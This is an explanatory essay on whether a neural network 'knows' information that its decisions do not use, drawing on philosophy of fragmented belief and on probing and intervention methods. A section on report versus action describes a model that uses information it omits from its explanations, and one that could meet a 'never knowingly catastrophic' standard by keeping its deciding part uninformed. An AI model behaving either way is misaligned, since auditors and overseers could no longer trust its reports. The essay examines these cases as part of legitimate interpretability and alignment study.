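# When part of an AI system holds information that its decisions do not use

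## The question and the background it needs

A neural network can hold information in one part while the part that produces its decisions does not use it. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to screen transfers. The network reads the record of a transfer (the amount, the time, the two accounts and the message the customer typed) and outputs either "approve" or "block". It approves a transfer of £9,000 that turns out to be fraudulent. An engineer examines the run and finds that the network's middle layers had marked the transfer as fraudulent well before the network produced its answer. Those layers showed a pattern that appears for fraud and hardly ever for anything else.

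Did the model know that the transfer was fraudulent? The engineer might say yes, since the network derived the mark from the record without anyone's help. A colleague might say no, since whatever produced the approval ran just as it would have for an honest transfer. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about this, and most of their answers depend on details that the story leaves out: where the mark was, what else in the network could pick it up, and whether the output would have changed if the mark had been missing. Asking about those details requires a rough picture of how the network works.

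### How a transformer computes an answer

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, and the payment model can be one too. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a fixed sequence of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. The vector that the layers update at a token position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the residual stream as the shared channel through which a transformer's components exchange information.

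A standard layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads, many of them side by side, move information from one token position to another. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately; MLPs transform what is already there and often retrieve facts. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the update is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

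where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the layer's attention heads have added their part. (Barez and colleagues leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector, and nothing here depends on it.) Apply the rule from the first layer upwards and the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything that every component has added so far.

Components write to the stream by adding to it, so if layer 20 of the payment model writes a fraud mark, the mark is still part of the sum at layer 40 unless a later component has added its opposite. But the mark can be in the sum without any later component reading it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that heads and MLPs read the stream through linear projections defined by their weights. An attention head's projections map the stream to a much shorter vector, so each head is unaffected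 by some directions in the stream.

Information also has to reach the position where the model produces its answer. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes two routes for information. The residual stream carries it vertically, through the layers at one position, and attention carries it horizontally, across positions within a layer. Suppose the fraud mark forms at the position of the recipient's account number. The answer comes from the last position, so some attention head has to carry the mark there. The head computes a "query" vector at the receiving position and a "key" vector at each position it could draw from. The better a key fits the query, the more of that position's content the head copies. If the match is poor, the head does not carry the mark across. Heads can also read only from their own position and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and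 Control* (2025) explains, and a head in layer 30 can copy only what the first 29 layers have written.

In the last step, the model turns the final vector into an answer. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a paper on why language models get balanced parentheses wrong, describes how this is usually done. The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix to get one score for every word in the vocabulary, then typically samples a word or takes the one with the highest score.

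A toy example shows how a network can hold a fraud mark that has no effect on its decision. The final vector has only two numbers, 5 for the strength of the fraud mark and 2 for the customer's good standing. The score for "approve" equals the customer's standing, and the score for "block" equals its negative. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network approves, and it would still approve if the fraud mark were 0 or 500. If one weight is changed so that the score for "block" becomes the fraud mark minus the customer's standing, that score is 3. "Approve" still scores 2, so the network now blocks, even though the vector is the same. Real vectors have thousands of entries, and a mark usually lies along a direction that mixes many of them, but the last step uses the same kind of arithmetic.

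### Weights, activations and files

The numbers in a network are either weights or activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next and make up the projection matrices of the attention heads. The network computes activations, which make up the residual stream, as it processes each input. Researchers call a pattern in either weights or activations a representation if it carries information about something.

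The payment model's weights might hold a regularity from its training data, such as that new accounts which receive several round sums in one day often belong to money mules (people who pass on stolen money for a fee). The weights hold this information even when the network is idle, but it affects a decision only when an input triggers the computation that uses it. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router also selects which of several MLPs will update each token's representation, and information in the unselected MLPs plays no part in that update. *Where is the Mind?* notes that all tokens still share the same attention layers.

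The fraud mark the engineer found was an activation. It concerned this transfer, arose during this run, and would normally have disappeared afterwards, except for whatever the software caches to avoid recomputing it.

Information can also be stored outside the network, in a case file, a database or notes from an earlier session. It doesn't affect the network until a program adds the text to the network's input or the network retrieves it with a tool.

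Surveys of AI memory tend to distinguish mainly between what is stored inside the model and what is stored outside it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups weights, internal states and caches as internal memory and separates them from external stores such as text records and search indexes. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same grouping. This distinction is sensible for an engineer deciding where to store things, but it is too coarse for the question of knowledge, because a fact in the weights may never have come up in the run that matters, whereas the fraud mark did.

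Whether information is stored inside or outside the model does matter to anyone who investigates afterwards. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts memory in visible, editable units with memory in a model's parameters. Han and colleagues rate external stores strongest on provenance, permissions and records of deletion, and parametric memory (their term for weights, activations and caches) weakest on auditing. The bank can read a case file directly, but to find the mark in the middle layers, researchers need to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from activations.

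### Report, reasoning and action

In the late 2010s, probes produced what Barez and colleagues call "a rich catalogue of information that was present in model activations". They add that researchers need to think hard about what they can conclude from presence alone. Han and colleagues similarly ask whether the memory in systems with memory stores improves later behaviour or is merely recalled.

Both concerns are about whether information is used. A process uses a piece of information when changing the information changes what the process does. Researchers can check this by intervening, which means altering the activation in the middle of a run and watching the output. Whether information is used depends on which process is considered, and three processes matter for the fraud mark.

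The first is report, meaning what the model outputs about the transfer when someone asks. The second is further reasoning. If the transfer is fraudulent, the bank should look at other payments to the same account, and a network that uses the mark this way might add those payments to a review list. The third is the choice of action, which here means "approve" or "block" and in a more autonomous system might mean running a program or sending an order.

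Any of these can have the information while the others lack it. The payment model might answer "yes, this looks like fraud" to a direct question and still approve the same transfer when working through the queue. Researchers call this mismatch a knowing-doing gap. The model might also put the recipient's other payments on the review list and approve this one.

The reverse mismatch, in which a model uses information that it does not report, is easier to overlook. The mark might cause the model to block a transfer it would otherwise have approved. Asked for a reason, the model might mention the size of the payment and nothing about fraud. This can happen because the computation that produces the report has to access the mark separately, and a question about reasons may set off a computation that never does. Training can also discourage certain answers without changing the decisions they would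 have explained. So when a model does not mention something, the omission is poor evidence that the information has no effect on what the model does. An auditor who only interviewed this model would wrongly conclude that it had no information about the fraud.

A payment model can wrongly approve a transfer even when its fraud mark reaches the decision. The forum post *some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* describes a model that classifies a gunshot victim as uninjured. The model may lack an adequate concept of injury, or it may predict the wound but have wrongly learned that its users care only about injuries from swords and knives, because those were almost all the injuries in its training data. The payment model could fail in the second way if training only ever penalised card fraud. The mark on a transfer would then reach the decision but have no effect, because the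 model lacks information about what the bank wants. The post leaves open whether this second kind of failure is one of capability or of alignment, but tentatively suggests that more capable models would do better.

### Why a standard about knowing needs an answer

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One possible requirement is that a system never take an action it knows to be catastrophic. This never-knowingly-catastrophic standard is appealing largely because it tolerates honest mistakes, which nobody can promise a system will avoid. A commenter on the forum post *worst case thinking in ai alignment* thought good predictions were impossible in the worst case, but hoped that a robot that does not deliberately murder its owner was a sensible goal even then, though perhaps not a feasible one. Anthropic draws a related line in its constitution for its Claude models.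 The constitution's hard constraints, a short list of things Claude should never do, are centrally meant for cases where Claude would act "knowingly and intentionally" or thinks it quite likely that an action belongs on the list. Claude could contribute unknowingly to a pandemic without violating one. The transfer in the earlier example could instead be an order for synthetic DNA, where the middle layers mark the sequence as dangerous and the output places the order. Whether that order violates a standard that forbids only knowing catastrophes depends on how the standard treats information that the deciding part never received. If such information does not count, a developer could meet the standard with a system whose deciding part learns very little. But hardly any large system could meet it if all the information in the system counts, even a line in a file that no process opened.

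What the right rule is may depend on how the information went missing, and there are at least six ways for that to happen. In the payment case they would look like this:

- The network retrieves the fact that the recipient is a convicted fraudster, but only in its last few layers, after earlier ones have settled on approval.
- It retrieves the fact when the record gives the recipient's account number and fails to retrieve it when the record gives only a name.
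- A middle layer writes the fraud mark and later components cancel or outweigh it, much as faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones in *Failure by Interference*.
- A probe can read the mark in every layer up to the last, yet the mark moves the scores for "approve" and "block" so little that the answer stays the same.
- The process that writes fraud warnings to customers draws on the mark, and the process that approves transfers has no access to it.
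- A separate screening model has already identified the fraud, and the software that joins the two models never passes the finding on.

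## Philosophical accounts of fragmented belief

People, too, have information that guides only some of what they do. The philosopher Andy Egan gives an example in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. When Lucille is asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she hesitates, then admits that she doesn't know. When she is asked whether the child's name was Gretl, she answers "Yes, of course". Both questions are about the same fact, and Egan uses the case to challenge the usual ways of describing what a person believes.

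Philosophers usually describe a person's beliefs with a single object, such as a consistent list of propositions or the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that the person has not ruled out. Another option is a credence function, which gives each proposition a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the person is in it. That one object has to explain everything the person does on the basis of belief. If Lucille's credence that the child's name was Gretl is 0.95, she should have answered the open question. If it is 0.1, she should not have said "of course". A number in between predicts that she would hesitate over both questions, which is also wrong.

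Lucille's trouble is with recall, but the same thing happens in planning. A friend of Egan's was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power failed. The friend went upstairs to check email instead, flipped the computer's switch, and was embarrassed when nothing happened. The friend already knew that computers need electricity. To explain the trip upstairs, we want a belief state in which the computer will probably work, but to explain the embarrassment, we want one in which it obviously won't.

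### Lewis's street and railway

David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) describes a muddle in his own beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

Egan describes behaviour that might go with these beliefs. When someone asks Lewis which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. To get from the street to the tracks, or back, he sets off at right angles to the one he is on. A single consistent map of Princeton would have to leave out one of the three beliefs, and would then conflict with one of these habits.

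Egan thinks that crediting Lewis with a single inconsistent map gains very little. It is hard to imagine how someone would act if he took Princeton to be geometrically impossible, and Lewis acted sensibly, using one map on the street and a different one on the train. He didn't choose directions at random or give up on getting anywhere. Egan, following Lewis, therefore credits him with two maps, each of them consistent. Nassau Street and the tracks both run east–west on the street map and north–south on the train map. Both maps show the street and the tracks as parallel, so that belief guides him everywhere. Once Lewis had put the maps together, he concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest.

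Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984) from his theory of belief. On that theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. These dispositions can vary with the situation and the kind of action, so a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which explains a different part of what they do.

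Stalnaker had a further reason to want more than one belief state. He represented each state as a set of possible worlds, which implies that a person with only one state believes everything that follows from their beliefs. They also believe every truth of logic and mathematics, since those hold in all possible worlds. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and dividing beliefs among separate states, or fragments, reduces it. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) gives the example of a person who believes that it is raining and that rain means AC Milan's match is off. If both beliefs belong to one state, the match is off in every world in that state, so the person believes that too, however little thought they have given it. If the beliefs are in different fragments, the person may not conclude that the match is off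 until they put the two together.

A description of a fragmented mind has to include which activity each body of belief guides, as well as the beliefs themselves. Egan imagines a counterpart of Lewis who has the same two maps but quite different habits, because he uses the train map on the street and the street map on the train. Attaching a time or a place to each map is not enough, because a person can draw on different beliefs for different activities at the same moment. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a chess player, Ron, who draws on one set of beliefs to play expertly and another to give his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games.

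### Access tables

In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo use a table to represent the information a person has. Each row pairs an "elicitation condition", the condition under which the person accesses information, with the information they can use immediately under it. Elga and Rayo introduce the idea with telephone directories. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed subscribers by number. An ordinary phone book contained the same listings ordered by name, so a hacker who had a number and needed a name would have had to read hundreds of pages.

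Memory can work like a phone book, which makes it easy to find an address from a name but hard to find a name from an address. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows her, he immediately says that she lives in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he struggles to answer. He could redirect a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through her closed door.

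Their best-known example is a word puzzle: is there an English word that ends in "mt"? Many people get stuck, although they have known the answer for years. The word is "dreamt". They can spell it, and if someone had announced beforehand that it ends in "mt", they might fairly have replied that they knew that already. So why is the puzzle hard? Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine two people looking at four blanks followed by "mt". One of them fills in "drea" and the other writes nothing. The table for the person who is stuck might look like this:

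| Access condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Using "dreamt" in an essay | "Dreamt" is an English word spelled d-r-e-a-m-t |
| Answering "Is 'dreamt' an English word ending in 'mt'?" | "Dreamt" is an English word spelled d-r-e-a-m-t |
| Filling in the blanks before "dreamt" has come to mind | Nothing that helps |
| Filling in the blanks once "dreamt" has come to mind | "Dreamt" is an English word spelled d-r-e-a-m-t |

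When the person finally thinks of the answer, they gain access to the spelling for a new purpose. Elga and Rayo doubt that the person also gains new information.

Tables can also distinguish between people who fit the same ordinary description. Suppose a witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness does the opposite. Both are confused about whether the culprit had a beard, and one might say that each believes both that he did and that he didn't. Neither description predicts what either witness will do at the next line-up, but a table with one row for line-ups and another for sketches does.

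The rows can differ in the action a person performs as well as in the question they face. Elga and Rayo discuss D.F., a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition. She was very poor at describing the angle of a slot or showing it with her hand, yet she could post a card through it without error. In a more familiar case, all competent cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, but most of them will say they start by steering right.

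For Elga and Rayo, a person has access to information if they can use it quickly, whether or not they had it stored in that form beforehand. They borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. They are also neutral about mechanism. A row in a table need not correspond to any part of the mind or brain, and two creatures with completely different brains could have the same table.

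Elga and Rayo suggest deciding whether a person believes something by asking whether the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with the belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will look there when thirsty, offer a guest a drink and be surprised to find the shelf empty. A person who did only one of these things would be a doubtful case. The test has no exact threshold, because Elga and Rayo think the relation between tables and beliefs is too messy for one. They find it tempting to use a simpler rule, on which a person believes something if it appears in at least one row, but they reject it. In 1996 Lewis tentatively adopted a similar rule for knowledge, on which a person knows something if any one of their compartments does.

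### Choosing with part of the information

The same tables can support a theory of rational choice. Elga and Rayo begin with an example in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has left the solution on a note within easy reach. Watson should obviously look at it. But standard decision theory gives him a single credence function that obeys the laws of probability, which require credence 1 in every logical truth. On this theory, Watson is already certain of the solution, so the small effort of looking is wasted.

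It won't do simply to drop the laws of probability, because then nothing would stop Watson from being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Could he be required to respect the obvious entailments and no others? Elga and Rayo show that a single credence function cannot do this. Take a chain of sentences in which each obviously entails the next, and let $q(A)$ be Watson's credence in sentence $A$. To respect each step he must be at least as confident of each sentence as of the one before it:

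$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n)$$

It follows that $q(A_1) \le q(A_n)$, even if it would take a logician hours to find the step straight from the first sentence to the last.

Their answer is to give Watson more than one credence function. Each row of his table, now for a "choice condition" $c$, has its own function $P_c$, and each of these obeys the laws of probability. In its simplest form, the rule for choosing is to pick the option $a$ with the highest value of

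$$EU_c(a) = \sum_w P_c(w)\,U(a,w)$$

where $w$ ranges over possible worlds and $U(a,w)$ is how good the result of $a$ would be in $w$. If a person's table has only one row, this is the standard rule.

Suppose that entering an answer to the "mt" puzzle costs £1 and a correct answer wins £10. In the row where "dreamt" has come to mind, the credence that it is a word spelled that way might be 0.99, so entering "drea" is worth 0.99 × £10 − £1, or £8.90. In the row where it hasn't, the credence might be 0.05, and the same entry is worth −£0.50. It is therefore rational to enter in the first condition and pass in the second. Despite the low credence in the second row, someone who hasn't thought of "dreamt" isn't confident that there is no such word. Elga and Rayo accept this, and they deny that a single row gives a person's actual confidence.

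The laws of probability still require every logical truth to have a credence of 1 in every row, so Watson must be ignorant of something else. The theory uses Stalnaker's idea that a person who doesn't know a theorem lacks the information that a certain string of symbols expresses a truth. That is a fact about language that could have been otherwise, so it can have a high credence in one row and a low one in another.

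The rule assesses a choice only by the information the person brought to it. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, objects that people also go wrong at an earlier stage. Someone who has promised to collect the children from school forgets and keeps working. Working is the best option given what they have in mind, so the choice satisfies the rule, but they should have had the promise in mind. Egan argues that a theory of fragmented agents also needs a standard for which information they ought to bring to a decision, and the table doesn't provide one.

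### Fragments as stores in memory

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, claim much more than Elga and Rayo do. They think that memory really consists of separate stores, which a person can access independently. They reject the "web of belief" picture, in which all of a person's beliefs form one network and guide action together. They hold that a mind removes contradictions within a store but doesn't automatically look for contradictions between stores. They also think that learning normally changes one store at a time, and that several stores can hold copies of the same belief.

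Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw on experiments to argue that belief is fragmented. In a study by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read thirteen messages, one at a time, about a warehouse fire. According to the fifth message, the room where the fire began contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and in one version of the experiment the next message withdrew this claim. Ten minutes later, the participants answered questions about the fire. Ninety per cent of those who had seen the correction still mentioned the paint or the gas, for example by attributing the toxic fumes to burning paint. Yet over 90 per cent of those who had received the correction straight away recalled it when asked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that participants stored the claim and the correction separately, and retrieved the claim when asked about causes but the correction when asked about corrections.

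Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite Vul and Pashler (2008), who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them again without warning. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone, and the gain was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. If people had used everything they knew the first time, a second guess should only have added noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the guesses came from different stores of information, with different errors.

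They also sketch how a mind finds the right store, though they admit the sketch is speculative. In this sketch, most stores have a place as their heading. If you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café, it goes into the store for that café, and a reminder of the café will help you recall it. A search begins with the store that your surroundings have already opened. If that fails, it moves to a store whose heading matches the topic, then to one that matches something else you have noticed, then to a recently used one, and finally to the largest.

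These experiments are good evidence against a single web in which every belief is always available, but weaker evidence for separate stores, because one large store with an unreliable search could produce the same results. Bendaña and Mandelbaum more or less grant this in a footnote. They see no important difference between two databases that a person can open only one at a time and a single database of which the person can reach only half, and they do not know how to tell bad searching from bad filing. Egan also suspects that their view has difficulty with Ron, whose surroundings are the same when he makes good moves and when he gives bad advice.

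### Information inside a single system

On all these accounts, a fragment can contain beliefs. Stephen Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) concerns information that he thought should not count as belief at all. "Doxastic" means "to do with belief", and subdoxastic states are psychological states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. For instance, the visual system uses information about the image on each retina to estimate how far away things are, and the language system uses rules of grammar that most speakers have never heard of.

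Stich pointed to two differences between these states and ordinary beliefs. First, people can usually become aware of their beliefs and report them, whereas a speaker cannot report the rules of grammar by introspection. Second, only ordinary beliefs can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose your language system contains a certain rule, and you come to believe that if this rule is correct, then a famous linguist is mistaken. You will not conclude that the linguist is mistaken, though you easily would if you believed the rule because you had read it in a textbook. Your language system uses the rule to understand and produce sentences, but your general reasoning has no access to it.

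D.F.'s information about the slot looks like a candidate for the same treatment, since she couldn't report it and it seems to have served only to guide her hand. Elga and Rayo can give it a row in a table without deciding whether she believed anything about the angle. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also allow readers who want to reserve "belief" for something grander to read "information" instead. But the states themselves differ in how isolated they are. Lewis's street map combined freely with most of what he knew, such as where Ottawa is, except the train map, while the rule of grammar combines with hardly anything outside the language system. Anyone who follows Stich therefore has to decide how isolated a state can be and still count as a belief.

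### Whether fragments explain anything

Aaron Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it was supposed to explain. His example is an imagined man, Magellan, whose beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street are as muddled as Lewis's were. A defender of fragments might propose a law that if Magellan believes something, and the fragment containing that belief is active, he will act as if it is true. Norby can find no other account of a fragment's being active than that its beliefs are guiding Magellan's behaviour. The law then reduces to the claim that when Magellan is disposed to act as if something is true, he is disposed to act as if it is true.

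Psychologists could fill the gap by discovering when people retrieve particular memories. They already know that people recall a memory more easily if they have used it recently or often, and that a cue such as "Sal" may help someone remember that Oregon's capital is Salem. Norby replies that these findings would then explain the behavior without any need for fragments. The findings also fit poorly with the idea of fragments. A picture of an octopus can bring back facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, although on the usual view a single memory system handles both.

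A more modest claim is that a person who believes something will act on it in some circumstances. Norby thinks this is too weak to identify belief. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you don't correct them, and you talk about "the man with the gold tooth" for the rest of the conversation. So in some circumstances you act as if the tooth is gold, even though you don't believe it is.

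The gold tooth is the easiest of these points to answer. Elga and Rayo ask whether the table predicts enough of the behaviour that goes with a belief, so information doesn't count as believed just because it appears in one row. You stop behaving that way when the conversation ends.

The charge of redescription is harder to answer, and the best reply is to limit how finely the table divides up a person's circumstances. A table with a separate row for every question anyone could ask Lewis would fit whatever he did. Elga and Rayo therefore want rows that are fine enough to capture as much as possible of what a person is rationally disposed to do, but coarse enough to keep the description systematic. A short table of this kind does more than list what Lewis does. With just two rows, one for the street and one for the train, it covers pointing, giving directions and planning walks he has never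 taken, and it would be wrong if he got on the train and pointed across the tracks for north. Egan accepts that fragment theories need some principled limit of this kind, and calls finding one an open and urgent problem.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum can give a different answer, because real stores should have effects that we would not expect from a list of cues. In a study by Hupbach and colleagues (2008), participants learned twenty everyday objects from a blue basket, and later learned a second set laid out on a table. Before learning the second set, some participants were reminded of the first session and returned to the same room. When they tried to recall the first set, they wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first set when recalling the second. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the reminder reopened the first store and the new objects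 were added to it. This would explain why some memories are recalled together, but one experiment can't show that all belief is organised this way, and the examples of the octopus and the spider suggest that the stores would have to be very small.

### Information cut off and conclusions never drawn

In his 2004 blog post *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that fragments can't describe some failures. He considers a poor chess player who knows the rules and can see the board. The rules and the position together imply that one move is better than another, but the player chooses the worse one. If a fragment contains everything that follows from its contents, the fragment behind this choice must have lacked either the rules or the position. But the player took both into account. One commenter replied that a weak player can't look far enough ahead. Schwarz answered that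 someone who explains every such failure by fragments can't say that, because on their view a player who has brought the rules and the position together already knows which move is better.

Schwarz returns to the subject much later in *Logical omniscience*. He agrees with defenders of fragments that the player isn't ignorant in any ordinary sense, because none of the individual steps would be news if someone explained how the move leads to checkmate. But he knows of no fragment model that accounts for why people can typically combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, yet fail with seven or eight.

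Bjerring and Tang turn the objection into a proof about any theory that treats fragments as sets of possible worlds. Let $\Gamma$ be a set of premises from which a sentence $C$ follows. They show that if one fragment contains every premise in $\Gamma$ and every rule needed to derive $C$, then that fragment also contains $C$. Suppose that "A", "if A, then B", and the rule that allows us to infer "B" from them are all true in every world in the fragment. Then "B" is true in every one of those worlds too, and can serve as a premise for the next step. The same reasoning applies to each later step, however long the derivation is. Someone who holds a couple of axioms and a rule or two in a single fragment would therefore know theorems that no one has proved.

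A defender could insist that the premises and the rules never share a fragment. Bjerring and Tang reply that this breaks the mind into implausibly small pieces. We could not predict whether someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, will conclude that it has many fountains. Elga and Rayo want their agents to be able to draw at least that inference.

People sometimes know a rule as a general pattern but fail to recognise particular instances of it, usually because they haven't grasped the logical form of a sentence. This probably doesn't explain Bjerring and Tang's case, because they assume a person who understands every sentence involved.

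The most promising defence appeals to salience. Elga and Rayo hold that an entailment is obvious to a person only when they have the relevant sentences in mind, so a person can miss the conclusion of a long derivation because they have not thought of it. Bjerring and Tang respond with a conclusion built entirely out of salient parts. From "S" and "T" one gets "S and T", and from this and "T" one gets "T and (S and T)". Salience does not seem to explain why someone attending to every part of the last sentence would miss it. A natural answer is that people can have all the parts in mind without having put them together. But that answer no longer explains the failure by fragmentation, because the person has everything they need in one fragment and has not made the inference.

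*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes that a system can fail to use information because it has not processed it, and offers this as a general alternative to fragmentation. Its first example is a simple machine of Stalnaker's that receives two whole numbers and has a separate component to work out whether each is odd or even. If the numbers are 1571 and 1591, both are odd, so the machine carries enough information to settle that their sum is even, but nothing it does depends on whether the sum is even. If a third component is added to compare the two results, the machine's output will track whether the sum is even. Without that component, the machine never computes the answer, so there is no answer stored in a separate fragment.

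The paper therefore defines a system as having access to a piece of information, in a given condition and for a given behaviour, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information. Strangely, this implies that the machine with three components lacks access to whether its first number is odd, although one component computes this. The machine's output is the same for two odd numbers as for two even ones, so it no longer depends on whether the first number is odd. The paper doesn't count this information as a fragment either, because a fragment has to guide behaviour in some circumstances and this information never does.

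To explain Bjerring and Tang's case, *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a machine that tests whether one formula entails another by transforming the first formula step by step until time runs out. It can get from A to B in time, and from B to C, but not from A all the way to C. People behave the same way, and the time limit explains this without dividing their beliefs into fragments. A similar explanation would fit Schwarz's chess player, who can combine three facts before having to move but not eight. The paper holds that every failure of access can be explained this way, whereas Stalnaker thought that only some could. For human beings this remains a proposal, since it depends on evidence the paper doesn't supply about which mental steps people take and how much time or effort each one requires.

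Jack and the chess player show why the two kinds of failure should be distinguished. Jack has his neighbour's name in memory, and hearing the first syllable of "Beatrice" would probably bring it out. Reminding the chess player of the rules would not help, because the player is already using them. More time would help, or someone to go through the moves. The "mt" puzzle falls between the two cases. The spelling of "dreamt" is in memory, but a person who needs a word with a certain ending may have to search much of their vocabulary, like a hacker with the wrong phone book. Access tables don't record this difference, because Elga and Rayo count information as accessible whether a person looks it up or works it out, provided they do it quickly.

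Sometimes the behaviour fits either diagnosis. In one version of the power cut that Egan considers, the friend's belief state about the television included the outage, but the one about the computer did not. Alternatively, the friend may have had all the relevant facts in mind and not drawn the conclusion. If the friend took a torch upstairs, they were already using the information about the outage on that trip, and had failed only to infer that the computer would not work either. A defender of fragments could still give the torch and the computer separate rows in a table, but Norby objects to that kind of table.

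## Testing whether information affects what a model does

Researchers can look inside a neural network, whereas nobody could look inside Egan's friend to see whether the friend had the power cut in mind on the way upstairs. They usually start with a probe, to find out whether they can read a piece of information from the network's activations. They then intervene to find out whether the output depends on that information.

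### How to train a probe

Suppose the bank's engineers want to know whether layer 20 of the payment model carries a fraud mark. They gather a thousand old transfers that investigators have already sorted into fraudulent and honest, run each one through the model, and save the layer-20 vector at the last token. Let $x_i$ be the vector for transfer $i$, and let $y_i$ be +1 if the transfer was fraudulent and −1 if it was honest. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and predicts fraud if the total is positive. Training looks for the weights $w$ and the constant that make this quantity as small as possible:

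$$\sum_i \log\left(1+\exp\left(-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\right)\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. For a fraudulent transfer, a total of 3 adds 0.05 to the sum, while a total of −3 adds 3.05, so the sum penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in these thousand transfers. The payment model doesn't change. The engineers then test the probe on transfers they kept out of training.

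Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what a good result establishes. Let $Z$ be the label and $h$ the activation. The mutual information between them,

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all transfers are fraudulent, the uncertainty starts at one bit. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains, so a loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about fraud.

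It doesn't mean that the model uses any of them, because the engineers chose $w$ to match the investigators' labels without checking what later layers read.

### Changing an activation

One way to test for use is to remove the direction that the probe reads. If $w$ has length 1, the engineers replace the activation $h$ with

$$h'=h-(w^\top h)\,w$$

and let the run continue. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used this kind of removal to estimate how much a model's performance depended on a feature. A new linear probe may still find fraud in what is left. Harding discusses a method that deals with this by training another probe on the altered vectors, removing its direction as well, and repeating the process.

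Another option is patching, in which the engineers run an honest transfer through the model and copy some of the resulting activations into the fraudulent run. They can copy a whole layer, the output of one attention head, or only the value along a single direction. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about whether one thing causes another, both removed a direction from the model's hidden state and swapped the value along it. In a system built from several models, researchers can do the same with the messages the models send each other.

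Steering adds a vector to the activation, usually a multiple of the direction of interest. This can push the fraud mark well beyond any value a real transfer would produce, which makes weak effects easier to see but harder to interpret.

### A perfect probe and a weak effect

A small example shows how far a probe and an intervention can diverge. Suppose the payment model's hidden state is $(s,u)$, where $s$ is +1 for a fraudulent transfer and −1 for any other, and $u$ measures the customer's good standing. The approval logit, which is the score that the model turns into a probability, is

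$$z=2u-0.1s,\qquad P(\text{approve})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The model approves when the probability is above 0.5. A probe that reads $s$ is right about every transfer. For a fraudulent transfer with $u=1$, the interventions give these results:

| Intervention | $s$ | Logit | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Remove the $s$ direction | 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Patch in $s$ from an honest transfer | −1 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
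| Steer by adding 24 to $s$ | 25 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

Flipping the mark changes the probability of approval by about two percentage points, and the model approves the transfer either way. Only the steering changes the decision, and it uses a value of $s$ that no transfer produces.

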